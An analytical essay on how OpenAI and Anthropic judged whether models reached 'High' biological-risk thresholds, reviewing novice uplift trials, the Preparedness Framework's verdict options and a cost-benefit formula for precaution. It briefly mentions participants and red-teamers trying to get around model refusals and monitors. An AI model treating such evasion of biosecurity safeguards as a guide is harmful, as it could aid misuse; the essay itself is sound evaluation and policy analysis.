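The version of the model limits the result more than the statistics do. Participants used a pre-release version of the ChatGPT agent product, and OpenAI reported the experiment under safeguard testing. OpenAI's assessment of the model's capability lists seven other kinds of evidence but not the quizzes. In a related exercise, where biologists tried to get around the protections, the pre-release product had the model's safety training and early versions of the automatic monitor.

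Because the novices' model had safeguards, a small gain could mean that the model had little to offer or that the safeguards limited its help. OpenAI used the result as evidence about the safeguards, arguing that users were unlikely to collect dangerous detail bit by bit through harmless-looking questions because the novices had gained no significant uplift. That is a reasonable use of the quizzes, but they give little information about the helpful-only version, which might have produced a much bigger gain.

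The participants also fit the framework's definition of a novice poorly. A programmer or a physicist has a technical background, but perhaps not a relevant one. Someone who had studied biology would ask the model better questions but would also find more without it, so the model might help such a person more or less than it helped the participants. The experiment also lasted only an hour, while OpenAI expected that an attacker would have to question the model over weeks or months.

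### The GPT-4 study of 2024

OpenAI had already run a longer experiment with participants closer to the novices the framework describes. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to the internet alone and the other half access to the internet and GPT-4.

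Each participant did five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat. They had up to five hours, though the median participant finished in about three. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, which also wrote the tasks, marked the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. When marking for accuracy, they gave no credit for later steps that depended on an early step the participant had missed.

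| Average gain with GPT-4 (points out of 10) | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: includes the key steps | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness: includes the necessary details | 0.82 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 didn't make people faster, make their answers more inventive, or make the tasks feel easier. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift", and none of the gains was statistically significant.

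The finding of no significant difference depends heavily on how OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. The study made 50 comparisons, covering five measures on five tasks for two groups of people. At the usual 5% level, two or three of them would look significant by chance even if GPT-4 made no difference. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each p-value had to be below 0.1%. With 25 people on each side of a comparison, the true effect would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of meeting that threshold. OpenAI noted that if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction, the difference would have been significant.

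OpenAI argued that this kind of statistics may be wrong for the purpose. Researchers usually want to avoid reporting an effect that isn't there, but a company that wants early warning of a dangerous model has more to fear from missing a real one. With 25 people per group and a true effect of d = 0.5, a single test at the 5% level would detect the effect about 55% of the time. Accepting a 20% risk of a false alarm would raise that to about 82%.

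In the table, GPT-4 appears to have helped the biologists more than the students, but the study can't show how much of that gap came from expertise and how much from the model version. Only the biologists had a research version that did not refuse requests. The students had the ordinary GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of their conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% for the biologists. The biologists also asked more detailed questions.

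The students are still the closest match to the novice in OpenAI's framework, though they were more experienced than OpenAI had planned, with a median age of 25. Their model sometimes refused requests and couldn't browse the web, so 0.25 is probably an underestimate of how much GPT-4 could have helped them.

OpenAI also found that dangerous information was easier to get online than it had expected. It took this as a sign that the main obstacles are access to a laboratory and the skills to work there. The next experiments tested those skills.

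### Novices in a real laboratory

The first of these experiments was a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten staff members who had never done laboratory biology a routine three-day task with harmless bacteria. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model.

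On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished the task, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. This is very weak evidence because so few people took part. If o1 had made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in o1's favour about one time in four. Staff also gave hints to people who were stuck, which would have narrowed any gap.

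Romero-Severson and colleagues argued that studies of this kind shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and researchers would learn more from recording where people get stuck and how they use the model. In early trials, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Such records can help a company understand how uplift happens and decide where to place its safeguards. But to decide whether help is "meaningful", a company also needs to know how big the uplift is, which only a larger study can measure.

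#### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger experiment in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of the team work at the research organisation Active Site. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They switched off the models' safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous content.

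From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants attended 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. Together, these five tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials. The participants got goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who checked the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

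The researchers' main outcome, chosen in advance, was finishing the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

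So few people finished that the trial had little statistical power. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A panel of specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had forecast 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

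The intermediate results look better for AI. Of the people who had it, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those who didn't, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 people who came to at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The researchers also split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the group without AI. Anyone who got far in a task counts towards several steps, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, but it also favours AI.

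The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, so that results from tasks many people finished could inform the estimates for tasks few people finished. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% chance that AI helped at all. They added this analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

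The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't multiply novices' success at typical laboratory tasks by three or more, and weak evidence that they helped at all. It doesn't show whether any help was "meaningful", because a factor of 1.4 may or may not be enough to qualify.

#### How the trial relates to the High threshold

This experiment matches the wording of OpenAI's definition more closely than any other published one. Its participants had little or no relevant training, though many had a relevant education. The comparison group could use the internet but not AI, which is close to the 2021 baseline. The outcome was something made in a laboratory.

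The trial also gave participants in the AI group access to GPT-5, one of the two models in question, but only for about the last two weeks, after its release. Before that, OpenAI's strongest model in the trial was o3. The researchers didn't list ChatGPT agent among the models. OpenAI could not have used the results in either decision, since the trial was still running at the time and the paper appeared in February 2026.

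The trial left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and presented the work as separate tasks, some of them simplified. But participants also faced limits that an attacker would not. They couldn't study the tasks outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect. Trials measure the model and the user's skill with it together, and many people are slow to learn how to use AI well. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might help the model find out what went wrong. Other people may also build tools that make a model easier to use.

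However, Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. That doesn't prove that better training would be useless, because people may use the models more when they are struggling.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the panel thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. By that estimate, a 1.4-fold uplift would add much less risk. The forecast is an informed guess, but it is one of the few attempts to connect a laboratory result to the danger that the High threshold concerns.

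### Novices answering questions on a computer

In the same month, researchers at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a study with a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Participants could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

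In the study, ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Comparing each person's results with and without AI removes the effect of differences in ability between people. Another 47 people who had a technical education and could program worked on the coding and long design tasks, some with AI and the others without it.

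Across all the problems, novices without AI were right about 5% of the time, and novices with AI more than 17% of the time. Zhang and colleagues reported this as "4.16×" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 5% is odds of about 0.05 and 17% is odds of about 0.2. Novices with AI were right closer to three and a half times as often as those without it.

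The table gives average scores on some of the tests. A dash means that Zhang and colleagues gave no figure in the text.

| Test | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% |
| Molecular biology | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| DNA fragment design (coding) | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
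| Long virology design exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

Experts had taken four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had ample time.

More surprisingly, the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On molecular biology, a novice who copied the strongest model's answers would have scored about twice as high as the average novice with AI. Many participants checked the models' answers or compared models, but they evidently lacked the knowledge to do this well, and sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one or trusted the weaker model.

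The long virology exercise was the only one on which AI didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suspected this was because they had given every participant the main paper the task relied on, so no one needed a model to find it. The researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others.

The study's results for written questions also come from only ten people, some of whom may have been experienced at testing language models. A few participants found the questions for two public tests online. But the gains were large and appeared on seven of the eight sets, so these weaknesses are unlikely to explain them.

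Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory work that a model would have no reason to refuse. It does show that refusals did little to lower the scores, whereas they hindered the students in OpenAI's 2024 study.

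### The UK government's results

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run experiments of both kinds but has published little about them. In one, described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts had to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI didn't report either group's success rate, and the same ratio is consistent with very different rates. The AI group's rate would be about 34% if 10% of the internet-only group succeeded, and about 82% if 50% did.

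AISI also wrote that in its internal studies, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding differs from that of Hong and colleagues. AISI did not report the number of participants, the specific tasks or the results of a comparison group, so it is impossible to say why the findings differ or how much of the success was due to the model. AISI said it aimed to release more of this work, but its blog listed no post with the full results by late October 2026.

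### Why the results differ

In mid-2025, AI more than tripled novices' scores on computer-based problems but had no clear effect on whether they finished laboratory work. Both studies used models of about the same generation, so differences between models can't explain the different results.

Chance could explain part of the gap between the Active Site trial and the computer study, since only nine people in the trial finished the main sequence. It probably can't explain all of it, because the trial's upper estimate of the gain on a typical task was 2.62 times, below the computer study's overall gain of about 3.5 times.

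A more important reason is that the model can produce a written answer by itself. If a novice scores 5% and the model 40%, the novice can improve greatly by copying. Such an experiment mostly reproduces the model's own score, minus whatever the novice loses by choosing badly. In a laboratory, the novice still has to put the answer into practice and notice when something looks wrong.

Watching someone else may teach these skills better than reading does. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Everyone could watch videos, which helps to explain why more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. Their success left less room for AI to improve the results.

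Wrong answers also seem to have reduced the AI group's advantage in the trial's DNA task, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think the models were less helpful than they had first believed, while people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

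The DNA task suggests that the user's other skills matter too. On the computer-based version, people who could program raised their scores from 17% to 78% with AI. They could have a model write code to do the design, then run the code themselves. Few novices in a laboratory would think of doing that, or know how to check the result. As models get better at running such code, this obstacle should shrink.

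The laboratory results should carry more weight for the High threshold, because the definition is about creating a threat, not describing how to create one. A company should still take the computer-based results seriously, because they show that novices can now get answers as good as an expert's on many questions. Better answers alone won't raise novices' success much if what they lack is practical skill, but the gain could grow as the models improve if they lack both skill and knowledge.

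No published laboratory trial has tested the models of 2026, which score well above GPT-5 on SecureBio's questions. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out during it. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposed running a large trial about every six months and using it to check the quicker tests companies run on each model in between.

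## Choosing between not reached, treated as reached and reached

When OpenAI judged ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, nobody had finished a large laboratory trial with novices, and the other evidence was mixed. Both times, OpenAI decided to treat the model as High, which isn't among the options its Preparedness Framework lists for judging such evidence.

### The procedure and its three options

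OpenAI first decides whether the framework applies to a release. It applies to any new or updated product with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless a Safeguards Report (an internal document on a product's protections and remaining risk) already deals with its risks. Covered products include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

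Staff then run the automated tests and put the results in the Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. OpenAI asks for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how sound the tests are, so the group doesn't have to follow the scores mechanically.

Section 3.3 of the framework gives the group three options:

1. Find that the model has crossed the threshold, and recommend the matching safeguards if OpenAI hasn't already built and assessed them.
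2. Find that the model has not crossed the threshold, if the automated tests stayed below their indicative thresholds, and recommend no further action.
3. Ask for a deep dive, if the group needs more evidence before it can make a recommendation.

If a model scores above the indicative thresholds, the listed choices are to declare the threshold crossed or to ask for more research, and a finding of "not crossed" is not among them. OpenAI gives no rule for a model that is ready for release before the research is finished. In biology this will happen often, because a large laboratory trial takes about a year and OpenAI releases new models every few months.

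Treating a model as High fills that gap. OpenAI introduces the three options with the words "These can include", so the group may choose something else. Three other clauses come closer to describing what it did:

- If a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, OpenAI will start work on safeguards before it has made a formal determination. This is the nearest match, but it concerns preparing safeguards and doesn't describe a verdict.
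- OpenAI promises to take into account that its test scores are only lower bounds.
- The Safety Advisory Group may recommend investments that it forecasts will be necessary to keep the risk from upcoming models acceptable. This resembles the reason OpenAI later gave for GPT-5.

OpenAI asks for extreme caution with models that it forecasts will reach the Critical threshold, as well as those that already have. Its framework has no matching sentence for High. OpenAI may therefore treat a model as having reached High as a precaution, but the framework doesn't require this, so outsiders can't hold OpenAI to it.

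The missing option also leaves some consequences unclear. If a model "has" High capabilities in any area, OpenAI may require a separate report on misalignment, the danger that the model causes harm on its own initiative. OpenAI doesn't explain whether this also applies to a model it only treats as High. Its public summary of the biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent covers malicious users and theft of the model, but not misalignment.

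### Four verdicts in eleven months

| Model | Verdict in biology | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Medium, one level below High | A model can't replace hands-on laboratory skills |
| o3, April 2025 | Below High | On the cusp of meaningfully helping novices |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High | Small gains over models already on the cusp add up |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Treated as High | Still on the cusp, but OpenAI wanted to be ready for future updates |

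#### o1-preview

OpenAI judged o1-preview, its first reasoning model, under the 2023 version of the framework. It wrote in the system card that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat but did not enable non-experts to create one, because that takes hands-on skills.

Luca Righetti, later a senior author of the Active Site trial, disputed the evidence for this in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024). He pointed out that o1-preview had matched or beaten experts on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, and that OpenAI had not made this clear. o1-preview also did well on the tacit-knowledge questions, but OpenAI had published no expert score. The model scored below experts on a DNA-cloning test, but it did not have the same tools. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

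OpenAI could reply that its verdict didn't depend on those scores, since no written test can show that a model replaces manual skill. But if a lack of manual skill is enough to keep a model below High, no chatbot could reach the threshold, however good its advice. Under the definition, the model's help only has to enable a person with some training, who would do the physical work.

OpenAI's 2024 reason also applies equally to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, the two models it treated as High a year later. The specialists who tested ChatGPT agent still thought that an undergraduate would need practical skills the model couldn't supply. When OpenAI explained these decisions, it didn't mention its 2024 reason or why that reason was no longer decisive.

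#### o3 and the June warning

In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known threats. It repeated this when it released o3 in April, and added that it expected models to cross the threshold soon. The Safety Advisory Group still found o3 below High. OpenAI released o3 with a new monitor that could block some answers about biological and chemical dangers, an example of the early work on safeguards that the framework describes.

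In June, OpenAI warned that it expected upcoming models to reach High, and argued that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It still placed o3 below the threshold, according to BGR, a technology news site. In a footnote to the warning, OpenAI defined High as meaningful assistance to novices "with basic relevant training". The footnote left out the comparison with the tools of 2021 and the limitation to known threats.

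OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent came a month after this warning and was more an outcome the company had predicted than a response to a surprising test result. By then, it had been working on safeguards for biology and chemistry for more than a year.

#### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI based its July judgment on an "incremental improvement" over earlier models that were already close to the threshold. It acknowledged that each recent gain might look minor on its own, but believed that such gains could together move a model past the threshold.

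The argument supports a fixed baseline, but it is weaker as a reason for acting in July because it doesn't show which release would cross the threshold. If the threshold were 100 on some scale and each release added 2 points, a model at 99 would be one release away and a model at 90 would be five away. OpenAI's phrase "on the cusp" suggests that its models were close, but the company never published an estimate of the distance.

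The same reasoning, that a small step from the cusp justifies precaution, would also have covered o3. In capability, o3 was a small step up from the models OpenAI had described in February as on the cusp, but OpenAI placed it below High.

#### GPT-5

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 "remains on the cusp of being able to reach this capability", which is how it had described o3. The two models had also performed about equally well in SecureBio's tests, but OpenAI gave them different verdicts.

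OpenAI said that it was treating GPT-5 as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for updates that might make the model more capable. The framework's rules on which releases it covers help explain this. OpenAI updates a model many times after release, and a small update counts as a covered release only if it brings an unexpectedly large gain. A series of modest updates could therefore take a model over the threshold without any one of them leading to a full review. If the High safeguards are already in place, they apply whichever update takes the model over.

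This reason concerns OpenAI's own planning and adds nothing to the evidence about novices. OpenAI's explanation shows that the company had not seen signs of greater danger since April, though a reader who knew only that it had labelled GPT-5 High might conclude that it had.

### From "treating" to "meets" in 2026

OpenAI kept the cautious wording for about a year. In July 2026, it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, and it used the same word when it updated two of them in August.

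The first firmer statement about a flagship model appears to be in the GPT-6 Astra card of 3 September 2026. In the summary of results, OpenAI "determined that Astra reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry, but in the biology section it concluded that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High". In the GPT-6.2 card, published on 17 November and quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "meet" the High threshold.

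The published evidence didn't become correspondingly stronger, but OpenAI gave a different kind of reason. In 2025 it cited accumulated gains and readiness for updates, whereas for GPT-6 Astra it cited scores above the indicative thresholds on three of four tests. This is closer to the procedure in section 3.3, but it is still weak support for a firmer verdict, because one of those passes depended on credit for refusals and two of the tests may be saturated.

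For GPT-6.2 Astra, the results pointed slightly the other way. Scores on the High biology tests fell slightly, SecureBio found no distinct jump in ability, and the new tests Turner describes involved no novices.

A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI wrote one sentence for several verdicts. In September, "reaches" also covered the Critical level in cybersecurity, where OpenAI had much firmer evidence, and in November "meet" did the same. OpenAI may have chosen the verb for cybersecurity and let it apply to biology too. Another possibility is that unpublished results made OpenAI more confident. The September card mentions "previous wet-lab uplift studies" as part of its evidence but gives no results from them.

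The safeguards a user meets are the same whether OpenAI treats a model as High or says it has reached High, but the wording affects what a later experiment could show. A large trial that finds no uplift would be a reason to remove the label if OpenAI had applied it out of caution, but evidence that the company was wrong if it had claimed that the model met the definition. For GPT-6 Astra, the biology section is the better guide to what OpenAI believed, because that is where it weighed the evidence.

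### Why OpenAI could not rule the threshold out

OpenAI's statement that it lacked "definitive evidence" that a model could help a novice cause severe harm gives little information about how likely the model was to have that ability. The statement would be true whether the chance was 2% or 90%. The lack of such evidence explains why OpenAI didn't declare that the models had reached High, but not why it took precautions.

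A company that says it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold is making a stronger claim, because it has looked for good evidence that the model falls short and has not found enough. OpenAI used this phrase in August 2026 about Astra and the Critical level in cybersecurity. It didn't use the phrase in its verdicts on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, although its published results would have supported it.

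OpenAI could have ruled out High with automated tests only if scores were clearly low against a standard set in advance. For both 2025 models, the conclusion depended on which test and which human score a reader chose. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how many tests a model must pass or how to weigh one against another. In its biology results for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI compared the scores with human baselines but didn't identify any baseline as an indicative threshold. An outsider therefore couldn't check whether the condition for a "not crossed" verdict applied.

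Because OpenAI viewed scores as lower bounds on capability, it was even harder to conclude that the threshold had not been reached. Better prompts and tools might close a gap of a few points between a model and experts, but they are unlikely to close a large one, so a score far below expert level is still convincing evidence that a model has not reached the threshold.

An experiment with novices could have been more conclusive than any of these scores, but OpenAI's own quizzes had tested a product with safeguards, and the Active Site trial was still running. The Safety Advisory Group could have requested its own laboratory study under the framework, but the results would have come long after the planned release dates.

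### When precaution is worth its cost

A company that can't settle whether a model has reached High must still weigh the harm of acting too early against the harm of acting too late. Let C be the loss from needless safeguards, M the loss from a miss (releasing a High model without safeguards), and p the probability that the model has reached the threshold.

If the company applies the safeguards, it wastes C only when the model falls short, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If it doesn't apply them, it suffers M only when the model has reached the threshold, so the expected loss is p × M. Applying the safeguards is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

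**p > C / (C + M)**

If failing to safeguard a model that has reached the threshold would be 19 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the company should add them once the probability that the model has reached the threshold exceeds 5%. It doesn't need to believe that the model has probably done so. OpenAI could therefore sensibly treat a model as High while saying that it lacked definitive evidence.

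M is the harm from an attack multiplied by the added chance that someone carries one out, because most releases of a High model without safeguards would not lead to an attack. In the following invented example, an attack would kill 5,000 people, and needless safeguards would slow medical research enough to cause one death.

| Added chance of an attack if OpenAI misses | Expected cost of a miss | Treat the model as High if p is above |
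|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 lives | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 lives | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 lives | 67% |

The size of the attack is the same in every row, yet the probability needed to justify precaution ranges from 2% to 67%. The severity of a possible harm is therefore not enough to justify precaution by itself. Nobody has measured the number in the first column, so someone who thinks attacks are extremely unlikely, even with a High model available, could accept the formula and still conclude that OpenAI acted too early.

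The formula also assumes that safeguards work perfectly. If they prevent only a fraction s of the expected harm, M shrinks to s × M. At s = 0.5, the 17% in the middle row rises to 29%. The value of s also falls if attackers can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, so the case for precaution weakens as such models spread.

#### How the cost changed between April and August

C can also change between releases, which may explain why OpenAI classified o3 and GPT-5 differently. Treating o3 as High in April could have meant delaying it until sufficient safeguards were ready. By August, OpenAI had built such safeguards for ChatGPT agent, and it notes in its framework that it can reuse many safeguards in later releases.

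If this reduced C in the middle row from one life to 0.2, the probability needed to justify precaution would fall from 17% to about 4%. A 10% chance that a model had reached the threshold would then be too low to justify precaution in April but well above the required probability in August, with no change in the evidence about the model.

A less charitable reading fits the same facts. A company's own estimate of C is likely to include lost sales and a lost lead over competitors, which matter little compared with public safety. A company that gives these losses too much weight will tend to judge precaution justified only once it costs little. OpenAI has published no estimate of p, C or M, so outsiders can't tell which reading is right. Even rough ranges would help readers see whether a change of verdict came from new evidence, a new view of the danger, or a lower cost of acting.

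False alarms are a drawback. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, about 35% of the content that ChatGPT agent's second-stage monitor flagged as dangerous was not dangerous.

### Whether anything could show that a model falls short

One objection to this kind of precaution is that it can't be proved wrong. A high score counts towards High, but a low score doesn't count against it because it is only a lower bound on the model's capability. If OpenAI doesn't need definitive evidence either, it seems that it would treat every future model as High whatever the tests showed.

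OpenAI has accepted negative evidence in other verdicts. In the ChatGPT agent card, it judged the model below High in cybersecurity because the model did about as well as o3 and couldn't complete the realistic attack exercises without help, although OpenAI called those scores lower bounds too. In biology, GPT-6 Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four of the tests that OpenAI now uses for the Critical level, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical.

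Under the formula, precaution is justified only while p, the probability that a model gives novices meaningful help, is above the line. Evidence can push p below it. Suppose OpenAI starts with p at 30% and the line is at 17%. It then runs a trial that would detect such help 80% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time. If the trial finds no such help, p falls to about 8%, and precaution is no longer justified.

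Of 1,000 models in this position, 300 would help novices, and the trial would miss 60 of them. It would correctly find no effect for 665 of the 700 that don't help. So a model for which the trial finds no effect has a 60 in 725 chance, or about 8%, of being one that helps. That is below the line, so the company should drop the label.

A weaker trial wouldn't justify this. The Active Site trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. At that rate, a trial would miss 192 of the 300 models that help, and a model would still have about a 22% probability of helping after a result of "no effect". The company should then keep its safeguards even though the trial found no significant benefit, because the trial would probably have missed a benefit of that size.

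The objection keeps some of its force, because the automated tests for High can no longer support a negative verdict. OpenAI's recent models score well above the indicative thresholds on virology and TroubleshootingBench, so to reach one OpenAI would have to discount those scores or produce strong evidence from laboratory work. In September 2026 OpenAI accepted that laboratory studies could change its conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, but it didn't specify what result would. Without a figure fixed in advance, the company could explain away almost any trial, whether it showed too much uplift or too little.

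The other difficulty is that a trial's result will usually apply to a model that OpenAI has already replaced. A finding of no uplift would still lower the starting probability that a newer model has reached the threshold, but the gain in ability since the trial would raise it again.

### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced the same decision two months before OpenAI. On 22 May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards that its policy requires for models at CBRN-3, its counterpart to High. It called the step precautionary and provisional, and said it had not determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold. It took the step because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, which it had been able to do for every earlier model.

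This is the stronger of the two phrases, and it came from a rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold before releasing it with ordinary safeguards. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold. OpenAI's framework has no such "treated as reached" verdict. In terms of the formula, Anthropic had decided in advance to set a low line for p and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to release the model without extra protection.

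Anthropic also had more direct evidence. In a small trial, people planned on paper how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. For Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released on the same day with ordinary safeguards, the figure was about 1.7. Planning on paper is very different from laboratory work, and the Active Site trial later found a far smaller effect in the laboratory. But Anthropic's result separated its two models, while OpenAI's published tests put o3 and GPT-5 at about the same level.

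Anthropic noted that it takes longer to determine whether a model has passed a threshold as the model gets closer to it, and that adopting the higher standard early makes later releases simpler. This reasoning is close to what OpenAI meant by readiness in August. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

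## Whether help to experts would be the better measure

OpenAI's verdicts on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 depended on how much the models could help novices. Specialists were more confident that the models help people with laboratory training, but under OpenAI's definition that help doesn't count towards High.

The grid shows which threshold in the Preparedness Framework applies, depending on whether the model helps a novice or an expert and whether the threat is known or new.

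| Who gets the help | Known threat | New threat |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | High | Not named, but Critical in effect if the threat is highly dangerous |
| Expert | No threshold | Critical, if the threat is highly dangerous |

A model that could help a novice create a highly dangerous new threat could presumably help an expert do the same, so that cell falls under Critical even though the definition doesn't list it. Critical also covers a model that completes the whole production cycle without people, which doesn't fit in the grid because the model isn't helping anyone.

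OpenAI's framework has had no threshold for helping experts make known threats since April 2025, when the company removed the Medium level. It has one threshold for helping a biology student make a documented agent and another for helping a virologist design a highly dangerous new one.

Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, made a similar distinction in 2023, arguing that language models make existing methods accessible to more people, while specialised biological design programs extend what skilled people can do. High and Critical roughly follow that division, though real cases are less clear-cut. A plant biologist with a doctorate may be close to a novice in virology, and a modified version of a documented agent is partly known and partly new.

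### OpenAI's two pathways

OpenAI's own threat model for ChatGPT agent includes help to experts. OpenAI worked with outside biosecurity experts to map how someone might misuse the model, and settled on two main pathways. In Pathway 1, which OpenAI called "the threshold of record" for High, a novice uses the model to acquire or create a known threat and deploy it. In Pathway 2, which the outside experts raised, the model directly helps experts to create, modify and deploy known threats. OpenAI wrote that it had mitigated Pathway 2 as well before launch.

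Teran's commentary for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, listed the two as the main ways to misuse the model but did not rank them.

OpenAI could act on Pathway 2 without a threshold for it because its safeguards depend on the content of an answer, not the skill of the person asking. A novice and a virologist who ask for the same forbidden detail should both get a refusal. OpenAI also chose to guard steps that states, terrorist groups and lone attackers all have to complete.

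But experts and novices seldom need the same help. OpenAI's content policy for ChatGPT agent treats general explanations and conceptual overviews as low risk because they wouldn't directly enable anyone to do laboratory work. This makes sense for novices, who are stuck without the details, but an expert may already know the details and want only the overview.

SecureBio saw this pattern when it tested early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The models tended to discuss concepts but withhold practical instructions. SecureBio judged that this probably limits how much they help novices, but that they could still help an experienced person choose a research direction, spot the steps most likely to delay a project, and use design software. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts plan "remains a critical biosecurity consideration", using "critical" in its ordinary sense rather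 than OpenAI's. SecureBio ran its tests with OpenAI's external biology filter switched off, so the released product may block more.

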